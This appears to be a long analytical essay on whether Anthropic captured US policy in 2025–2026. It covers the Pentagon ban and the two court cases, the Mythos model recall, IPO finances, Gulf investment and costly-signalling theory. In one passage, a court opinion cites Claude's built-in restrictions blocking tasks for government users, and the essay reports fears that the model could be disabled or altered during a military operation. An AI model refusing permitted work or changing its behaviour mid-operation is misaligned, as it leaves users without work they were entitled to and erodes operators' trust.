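Lobbying and donations amount to capture only if government officials give in to them. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic is unusually well documented because two lawsuits made officials explain their actions to judges. In 2025 federal agencies bought the company's models. In 2026 the Pentagon banned Anthropic from defence work, other agencies tried out its newest model anyway, and the Commerce Department made the company withdraw two products from the market.

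### Contracts and clearances

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version built for national security customers, through partner companies. A defence security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. One partner, Palantir, built Claude into its work on classified networks, according to Anthropic.

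In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement to build prototypes, worth up to $200 million. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI got awards with the same ceiling. Amodei reasonably cited the agreement that October as a sign of good relations, but it gave Anthropic no advantage over these three companies, which are among its main American rivals.

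The following month Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, to supply Claude to all three branches at the $1 price. A price that low could win users and goodwill, but it was a favour to the government, and regulatory capture would require the government to do favours for Anthropic.

Anthropic attached a usage policy to these sales. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits on the Pentagon's systems and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

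### The quarrel begins

Anthropic's limits on surveillance had already caused friction by September 2025 because they restricted some work that the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement wanted to do. That autumn, the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, its new AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

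On December 4, 2025, Amodei went to Washington to repair relations. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that he met administration officials and senators from both parties to discuss AI policy and export controls. An Anthropic spokesperson stressed that the company agreed with Trump that America and its allies should win the AI race. Jones wrote that the administration saw Anthropic as a drag on the country's lead over China. The administration had also recently let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, although Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls.

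A much worse dispute began on the day of the visit. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, later told the court that in a contract meeting that day, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits.

### From "all lawful uses" to a ban

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services at the Pentagon (which now calls itself the Department of War) include a clause permitting any lawful use. Amodei and Michael spent the winter exchanging emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

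Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, according to a company executive whose account the government did not dispute. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. It is hard to reconcile treating Claude as too dangerous to use with treating it as too important to lose.

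Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on X and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that within hours OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon.

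Michael gave the official reasoning afterwards, in a four-page memo he signed on March 2, and Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." By then the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies were already removing Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban, and the company estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

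Michael argued in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain how. Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

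His account of the December meeting is a better argument. If Anthropic expected officers to phone it for permission, the Pentagon had a sensible reason to buy from another company. But that doesn't justify forbidding a company that makes aircraft parts to use Claude in its accounts department.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

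| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on the Pentagon's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | March 26: Lin blocked the designation and both February directives | April 8: three appeals judges refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: the government acted illegally | September 25: the designation is lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
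| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

At a hearing before the March ruling, Judge Lin said the ban looked like punishment for open disagreement. The Pentagon's lawyers replied that it stemmed from Anthropic's attempt to limit military use of Claude, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Lin's injunction only restored the situation before February 27, so the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

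The appeals judges in Washington were more cautious in April. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude under the 2018 law even while the California injunction remained in force.

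By August the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. That left its distrust of the company, which officials had tied to Anthropic's hostility in the press. Lin ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and that they had not given it a fair chance to respond first. She also ruled that Hegseth's designation violated the statute he had invoked. Because negotiations had continued, she found it hard to believe that anyone at the Pentagon feared sabotage.

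Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that the Pentagon couldn't be sure the model would work when needed. In one incident that Lin discusses, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

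The difference in wording partly explains the split, since a law about "any person" doesn't require the government to show that an American company is an enemy. But the judges also disagreed about motive. Lin, a Biden appointee, saw retaliation for public criticism, while Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, saw a buyer rejecting a supplier over a contract term. Morse argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

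The Pentagon moved to drop Anthropic's products without waiting for a final answer. Its chief information officer gave staff 180 days from early March to remove them. In September the department said it had stopped using them, including in Maven Smart System, Palantir's military targeting and analysis software. The BBC reported the change in early October.

The ban is poor evidence that Anthropic suffered for backing laws like SB 53, the position that had provoked Sacks's charge. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei told staff that the Pentagon disfavoured the company partly because it supported AI regulation, but neither court adopted that explanation. Lin's finding concerned Anthropic's public stand on weapons and surveillance, and the D.C. Circuit expressly rejected the idea that the Pentagon had acted because the company wanted more AI regulation.

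### Mythos and the June executive order

While government lawyers were defending the ban, other officials were working with Anthropic. The company briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let outsiders use Mythos Preview, a model that is alarmingly good at finding software weaknesses. On April 17 Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials. News outlets reported at about that time that NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to use it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had called Anthropic an unacceptable risk. By June, according to Goldstein, Anthropic had reportedly placed about six engineers at the NSA to help with offensive cyber operations.

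In early June Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers of advanced AI would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any intention to require a licence. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order provided the basis for a workable system but should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking and the courts. An act of Congress with clear criteria and a right of appeal could address both objections.

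The word "voluntary" soon looked doubtful. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing unspecified national security concerns. It used export controls, a legal power separate from the executive order. Anthropic withdrew both models entirely, perhaps because an online service can't easily check every user's nationality. They returned on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6.

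*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) argues that these episodes amount to a licensing system in practice. By mid-October the administration still hadn't published its framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether a developer could also share a model with foreign governments. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) took the June 12 directive as further evidence that companies and the public need more stable rules. Even companies that had bet heavily on Trump's earlier hands-off policy were dismayed, and some now missed Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

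Of the federal measures of 2026, this one is among the most likely to have come from Anthropic's warnings. The company told officials in April that its new model was dangerous in the wrong hands, and two months later they wanted to see such models early. The timing is only suggestive, since the government could have drawn the same conclusion from the model itself. If the warnings did produce the policy, the first two links of Sacks's chain would hold, but the rest would fail, because Anthropic lost the use of its best products for almost three weeks. By July, Sacks's former colleagues were operating something close to the "permissioning regime" he had accused the company of wanting, and Anthropic had been the first company that needed to regain permission.

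### Did any federal decision favour Anthropic?

The government treated four companies alike in its 2025 defence awards, and its 2026 ban gave Anthropic's competitors an opportunity. Government use of Mythos helped Anthropic's reputation, and perhaps its later sales. But agencies seem to have wanted the model because it was good at the job, and they could use it without any rule being changed in Anthropic's favour.

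The administration moved closer to what Anthropic asked for on China than on any other issue. The agencies' September statement on distillation and the November limits on Chinese use of overseas data centres may hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But they help OpenAI and Google about as much, and the administration had earlier approved the H20 sales that Anthropic's policy would have ruled out. Anthropic may have influenced the later decisions, but a government it controlled would hardly have been so inconsistent.

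A subtler argument is that the informal licensing itself favors large developers. A new company can read published rules and work out how to comply, but when the rules are unpublished, it has to learn what officials want by talking to them. That takes lobbyists, lawyers, staff with security clearances and a history of dealing with the agencies. Large developers have all of these, and they can survive a delay more easily than a start-up can. Donald Baker made much the same complaint about the Civil Aeronautics Board, and Lambert about the review of open models.

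This is a good argument for publishing the framework, and it may well describe how the system will work in a few years. It doesn't explain 2026 as well, because discretion helps the companies officials like, and the only company known to have pulled its models under a formal order that June was one of the largest. An incumbent could still benefit if its smaller rivals fared worse, but nobody outside the government can check that without knowing which models officials reviewed and how long each developer waited.

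Benefiting from officials' discretion is different from asking for it. Anthropic's June proposal and its leaked October draft would both have reduced officials' freedom to favour anyone, including Anthropic.

### What a failed strategy can show

Anthropic did not capture the executive branch in these two years by either test. Under Stigler's approach, capture depends on the effects of policy, and these were mostly bad for the company. Under Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition, only the chip and distillation measures could plausibly count as capture, and there is a serious national security case for them.

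Anthropic got few favours from the administration, but that doesn't show it never wanted any. Companies often seek advantages and fail, through bad luck, clumsy lobbying or an opponent with better connections. Sacks accused Anthropic of running a strategy, and his accusation could be true even if the strategy failed. Amodei's December visit shows that he wanted the administration's goodwill, but almost any chief executive in his position would have wanted it, whatever they meant to do with it.

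Different parts of the government also treated Anthropic differently. In the same spring, Hegseth's lawyers called Anthropic untrustworthy, Michael tried to finish a contract with it, and White House officials discussed working with it on Mythos. A company could be fighting the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and still be getting what it wants from an agency that writes rules for AI models. The Commerce Department would be the most relevant agency, because Anthropic's draft bill would give it the leading role. So far, the department's best-known decision about Anthropic is the order of June 12.

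## Revenue, the stock offering and Gulf investment

Anthropic grew enormously in years when the US government did little to help it. Whether it profits from the rules it supports depends on how it makes money, what investors think it is worth, and how a new law could change either.

### Revenue and customers

Anthropic had to disclose its finances when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (Prokerala, 2026) gives the annual figures, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) adds third-quarter figures from an amended filing.

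| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | – | – |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | – | $42.0 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Loss of $693 million | $80.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million | – |

Anthropic took in more revenue between July and September 2026 than in the first half of the year. But its quarterly growth slowed from more than 100 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz thought this was poor by Anthropic's standards, and blamed models that users disliked and an impressive rival from OpenAI.

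Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. In the twelve months to the end of September, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, and about 250 brought in more than $10 million. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Nearly half of revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic for customers.

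Safety laws can explain very little of this growth. SB 53 took effect only in 2026, Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, and Congress has passed no frontier AI law. If Mowshowitz is right about the third quarter, Anthropic also suffered quickly for releasing models that people didn't like, which doesn't usually happen to a company sheltered from competition. Export controls are a possible exception, since they may have kept Chinese developers from offering better and cheaper alternatives to Claude, but nobody has shown how much of Anthropic's revenue depends on that.

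### Why the net losses are so large

The net loss was $80.7 billion in six months, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Most of the loss comes from the accounting treatment of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion and promises the lender shares worth $1 billion. If the shares triple in value, the company owes something worth $3 billion. Under the accounting method Anthropic used, the company must record the extra $2 billion as a loss even though it has paid no money out, so the loss grows as the shares rise in value.

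Anthropic's charge of this kind came to $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 90 percent of the net loss. Mowshowitz points out that the notes had in effect already turned into shares. The conversion leaves the other shareholders with a smaller part of the company, but Anthropic never had to pay the charge in cash. The $42 billion loss for 2025 probably had a similar cause, since it was more than nine times that year's revenue and the company's value was rising fast.

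The operating results are a better guide to the business. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. In the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

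The company is therefore close to breaking even, but it has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic needs to keep growing to pay these bills, so a law that delayed its new models by several months could hurt it badly.

### From $61.5 billion to the largest stock offering

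Investors raised their estimate of Anthropic's value about 24-fold in twenty months.

| Date | Event | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private funding round | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | Private funding round | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Private funding round | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | Private funding round | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | Public offering at $83 a share | About $1.5 trillion |

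Fortune (2026) reported that the May round raised $65 billion and valued Anthropic above OpenAI for the first time. The public offering raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and several other technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

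Trading began on November 19. The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offering price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).

News reports gave different valuations of Anthropic, probably because they counted different shares. Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company at $1.5 trillion at the offering price, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put it at $1.3 trillion at the close, when the share price was higher. At the closing price of $97.17, the roughly 13.2 billion Class A and Class N shares in existence were worth about $1.3 trillion. A value of $1.5 trillion at $83 implies about 18 billion shares, which probably includes shares Anthropic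 may still have to issue, for instance to employees. On that broader count, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close.

At this size, small changes in policy are worth a lot of money. One percent of $1.5 trillion is $15 billion, or 375 times the $40 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action in its two donations of February and July 2026. Even a slim chance of a slightly favourable law could be worth many times those donations. But a slightly unfavourable law would be just as expensive, and Google, Meta and Nvidia have equally strong reasons to lobby. These sums explain why the companies spend money in Washington, but they aren't evidence of which laws Anthropic should want.

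### How a reputation for safety could pay

A company that lets Claude work inside its systems has to trust the model with code, records and often customer data. That trust is easier to win if Anthropic seems more careful than its competitors. Anthropic told investors that any safety controversy could seriously damage its business, even if Anthropic was not at fault.

Anthropic also needs researchers whom other laboratories would like to hire. Many of its 5,300 employees joined for the safety mission, and the company warned that if they come to feel it isn't living up to its values, morale could fall and some could leave. Supporting regulation publicly is therefore partly a way for Anthropic to keep its staff.

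The technology newsletter Newcomer describes Anthropic as sincere about the danger, citing its long record of concern, and calls it "endlessly amusing" that the pro-regulation stance has been good business anyway. Lansing, less charitably, treats the company's open concern about safety, including its support for SB 53, as good publicity that makes it look trustworthy to a suspicious public.

Both could be right, but neither describes regulatory capture. Anthropic would gain this kind of reputation by publicly supporting a law, so it would get much of the benefit even if the law failed. A company that cared only about its reputation might endorse popular bills without caring much what they did. It would also have reason to ask for less when it expected nobody to look. The bill that leaked in October fits that description well, as does Anthropic's quick promise to revise it.

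Safety can also reduce sales. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. Over the first nine months of the year that would be roughly $2 billion, which the company would give up if it caught every violator before they paid. Customers may like a careful supplier, but they also compare models, and Anthropic's reputation did not prevent the weak third quarter.

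### What Anthropic told investors about regulation

Anthropic discussed its politics at some length in the filing's risk section, and Lansing reproduces several of the passages. In one, Anthropic wrote that it has supported, and will probably keep supporting, rules that could "slow our growth relative to competitors." In another, it wrote that the standards it wants for AI that speeds up AI development would apply to Anthropic itself and could affect when it releases new models. It also complained that regulators can use its disclosures to demand more from it than from less open companies.

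These statements are only weak evidence against the capture charge. Taken at face value, they contradict it, since Anthropic was telling prospective investors that its advocacy might put it behind its competitors. But companies list risks partly to guard against lawsuits, and Anthropic had no reason to add that a rule might also keep competitors away. A company could have made the same statements whether it was pursuing capture or sincerely asking for costly rules.

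The political warnings are easier to check against events. Anthropic wrote that its positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the company's fears, including investigations, selectively applied rules, worse treatment in government contracts, and visa trouble for its staff. Its open disputes included a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the Pentagon case, and it thought its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom might attract antitrust scrutiny. Anthropic said it expected to continue its advocacy anyway.

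The filing also shows where regulation could hurt Anthropic most. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The compulsory waiting period that Amodei proposed at the end of November would slow this process, on which Anthropic's growth depends. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic told investors it would not do most of its pacing alone. A company near the front may keep its position despite the delay if every competitor has to wait too.

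### Gulf money

Before the public offering, Anthropic raised its money from private investors, and Gulf monarchies control some of the largest pools of private capital. Taking money from these governments was awkward because Amodei had argued that democracies should set the terms for introducing powerful AI.

Anthropic was at first selective about Gulf investors. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in the company in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. It did not object to buyers from the United Arab Emirates, and a firm linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of the shares. The money went to FTX's creditors rather than to Anthropic.

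In May 2025, during Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a huge campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. Nvidia also agreed to supply chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. OpenAI soon said it would build part of the Abu Dhabi campus. Anthropic opposed putting so much computing power in the region, and Sacks later listed the company's opinion articles about the Middle East among its offences against the administration.

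Two months after the Gulf agreements, Amodei told his staff in a message that Anthropic would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and published much of it. Amodei admitted that the decision would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't happy about it. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder for Anthropic without some of it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle on which to run a business.

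The Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, joined Anthropic's September 2025 funding round and invested again in the $65 billion round of 2026, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed technology investor, helped lead the February 2026 round. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between that round and the public offering, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, named MGX among the main beneficiaries.

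### Is a shareholding different from a data centre?

The charge of inconsistency is that Anthropic told the government it was dangerous to strengthen Gulf autocracies with AI, and then made money for them with AI. Amodei expected this complaint and gave two answers in the memo.

Amodei's first answer was that owning shares is different from controlling computing power. A government with a large data centre on its territory could seize the chips, steal the models running on them, threaten to cut off the power, or train its own models. He wanted purely financial investment, which gives a passive investor a return but none of these abilities.

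The distinction holds up well on formal control, because public shareholders cannot outvote the founders and the Trust chooses most of the board. It also holds up against the objection that money can buy chips. MGX's founding partners include G42, the Emirati company developing the Abu Dhabi campus, so profits from Anthropic could in principle help pay for the kind of project Anthropic opposed. But Abu Dhabi's state funds already held well over a trillion dollars. The Emirates had lacked American permission to import enough advanced chips, and a gain on Anthropic shares doesn't provide that permission.

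Informal influence is a bigger problem. An investor who may put billions into the next round can influence the company without a vote, and Amodei conceded in the memo that this gives Gulf funds some soft power. His remedy was to accept whatever money came without conditions and refuse if the funds asked for more in return. That depends on Anthropic holding firm when it most needs the money. The public offering has reduced the risk because the company can now raise capital from public investors, though with $895 billion of commitments it may want large investors again.

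One test of whether Gulf investment influenced Anthropic is whether the company said less about Gulf data centres after taking the money. Since September 2025, its main campaigns on exports have been about China. This could be a sign of softening, but it is weak evidence, because Anthropic had already lost the argument over the Gulf by then and had lobbied about China for years.

Amodei's second answer was that a company can, without contradiction, want a rule for everybody and still decline to follow it alone. He had wanted the government to stop all American AI companies from building large data centres in the Gulf, because otherwise each would gain by going further than the last. When that failed, he thought Anthropic had to make up some of the disadvantage in a less objectionable way. The argument is sound as far as it goes, since a person who favours higher taxes isn't a hypocrite for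 paying only what the law requires. But it can excuse a great deal, because keeping to almost any principle puts a company at a disadvantage once its competitors ignore it.

A ban on Gulf data centres would have helped Anthropic commercially, because OpenAI was planning to use one and Anthropic wasn't. But the ban would have bound Anthropic too, and the company could have sought a similar deal instead of asking the government to forbid them. The administration approved the projects anyway. The episode is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than of regulatory capture. When keeping a principle threatened its place at the frontier, Anthropic relaxed it and looked for the least harmful version of what its competitors were doing.

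### What the money predicts about policy

A company with these finances should want rules that bind all its serious competitors, since it can't afford to slow down alone. It should also want officials to follow clear procedures, because an unexpected order to withdraw a model would interrupt revenue while it still had to pay for computing. It should want to keep advanced chips from foreign rivals, and it should prefer rules it can describe to customers and employees as serious safety measures.

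Anthropic's requests to Congress match this list closely, but the match is weak evidence for the charge because an organisation that cared only about preventing a catastrophe would ask for most of the same things. It would want every developer covered, since one careless company could cause the disaster, and it would want chip controls if it distrusted the Chinese government.

Anthropic's incentives are a poor guide to how strict the rules should be. Demanding testing requirements might deter newcomers, but they could also delay the models Anthropic needs to sell. Which effect is larger depends on how fast the testers work, how many competitors are close behind, and whether Anthropic is ahead when the law takes effect. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the spring of 2026 but was struggling against it in the summer, so a law that would have protected its lead in May might have held it back in August.

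The two motives would lead Anthropic to different choices only when a rule or decision would cost it more than it would cost its competitors. A company interested only in profit should avoid such rules and decisions, but Anthropic told its investors that it might not avoid them.

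## Costly actions as evidence about motive

Anthropic gives up very little by telling investors that it might accept a loss for the sake of safety, so its defenders point to times when it seems to have accepted one. It kept a chatbot from the public, turned away customers, refused a contract and restricted its best model. Economists have a theory of when such a sacrifice reveals something about whoever makes it.

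### Spence's job market

An employer can't easily tell how well an applicant will do a job, and every applicant has a reason to claim they'll do it well. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked what the employer could learn from an applicant's education instead.

In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the weaker applicants 1, in money and effort, and the stronger ones 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A weaker applicant who gets the education ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the lower wage of 1. A stronger applicant ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. Only the stronger applicants study, so the employer can tell the groups apart, even though the education in this example makes nobody more productive.

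An employer can learn about applicants from their education only if getting it is harder for the weaker ones. If it were equally hard for everyone, they would all make the same choice. Benefits matter too, and the textbook chapter *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* states the condition as a difference in net benefit between types of sender. A long warranty, for instance, is a good sign because a company that makes unreliable products would lose money on it.

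In Anthropic's case, the hidden quality is motive. A company loses money when it holds back a dangerous model. If it cares about safety, it gets something it values in return, but if it cares only about profit, it gets nothing unless holding the model back makes money in some other way.

In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this theory to AI in a paper called *Decoding Intentions*. It defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. The paper distinguished four kinds of cost, two of which (installment and reducible costs) the political scientist Kai Quek had introduced in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*:

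- **Tying hands:** making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the start, for example to build facilities for testing models.
- **Installment costs:** committing to pay later, for example through continuing inspections.
- **Reducible costs:** paying at the start but recovering some of the money later, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

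A CSET paper used Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an example of installment costs, because the company gave up future revenue. The paper treated the delay as a more convincing signal than the safety report OpenAI had published with GPT-4. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious commercial reason to flatter Anthropic.

### How far an action should move the odds

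Suppose a company is either sincere, meaning it would give up substantial profit to make AI safer, or strategic, meaning it treats safety only as a way to make money. An observer who sees it make a sacrifice should ask how probable that action would be in each case. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(action if sincere) ÷ P(action if strategic)

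The observer then multiplies their earlier odds that the company is sincere by this ratio. Say they started with even odds, and think a sincere company would take the action with probability 0.6 and a strategic one with probability 0.2. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the probability that the company is sincere rises from 50 to 75 percent.

If the action also wins customers, a strategic company becomes more likely to take it, so the action is weaker evidence about motive. For simplicity, the sincere company's probability of acting stays at 0.6 in this table.

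| P(action if strategic) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 50% |

In the last row the action is evidence of nothing, however much it cost.

The starting odds matter too. If an action is three times as likely from a sincere company as from an insincere one, someone who first put the chance of sincerity at 10 percent would raise it to 25 percent, while someone who began at 90 percent would go to about 96. Sacks and Hoffman could therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether Anthropic is sincere.

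These probabilities are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. Companies also don't divide neatly into two types. Anthropic could be willing to give up $200 million for safety but not $20 billion, and its executives could disagree about how much to give up. The calculation is still useful because it makes people ask what a cynical company would have done.

### Four sacrifices

| Action | Date | Evidence of the cost | Possible benefit |
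|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the first Claude from the public | Spring 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI launched first; no measured loss | Time to improve the product; later credit for restraint |
| Stopped selling to companies under Chinese control | September 4, 2025 | "Low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, by an executive's estimate | Less copying of Claude; goodwill in Washington |
| Refused the Pentagon's terms | February 26, 2026 | An agreement worth up to $200 million, and a ban from defence work | Public approval; loyal staff |
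| Restricted Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | Lost sales; no measured loss | Publicity; less risk of liability; closer ties with partners |

Only the Pentagon agreement has a documented price, and $200 million was its ceiling rather than what Anthropic would certainly have earned.

#### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022. In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), the company wrote that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it had begun to deploy Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

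Anthropic's decision not to release a product in the summer of 2022 is stronger evidence about its motive because the decision was secret. Customers couldn't admire restraint they didn't know about, so a wish for publicity is a poor explanation. A more plausible cynical explanation is that a company little more than a year old wasn't ready to run a product for the public.

The cost is harder to establish. On a podcast in February 2026, Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive," according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He said he had worried that a release would start an arms race. NDTV reported that Anthropic lost its lead in the market because of the decision. A Reuters investigation, carried by Daily Sabah in June 2026, gives some independent support, finding that Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic's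 revenue in 2023 was only $41 million, but no one can say how much higher it would have been with an earlier launch.

The same investigation suggests that Anthropic didn't know what it was giving up. OpenAI also had unreleased chat assistants, and some of its officials were considering launching one in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told his staff to release a competing product as fast as possible. ChatGPT came out two weeks later and became the fastest-growing consumer application in history. OpenAI's officials probably wouldn't have considered waiting until March if they had foreseen that.

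The delay therefore failed to prevent a race, and news of the unreleased chatbot may have started one. That is a reason to doubt Anthropic's judgement, or its ability to keep a secret, but it has little bearing on motive. The delay is fairly good evidence of sincerity because Anthropic got no public credit for it at the time, though calling it a knowing sacrifice of the chatbot market overstates the case.

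#### Customers under Chinese control

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could still buy Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred sales to any organisation more than 50 percent owned by companies in countries where Claude isn't available.

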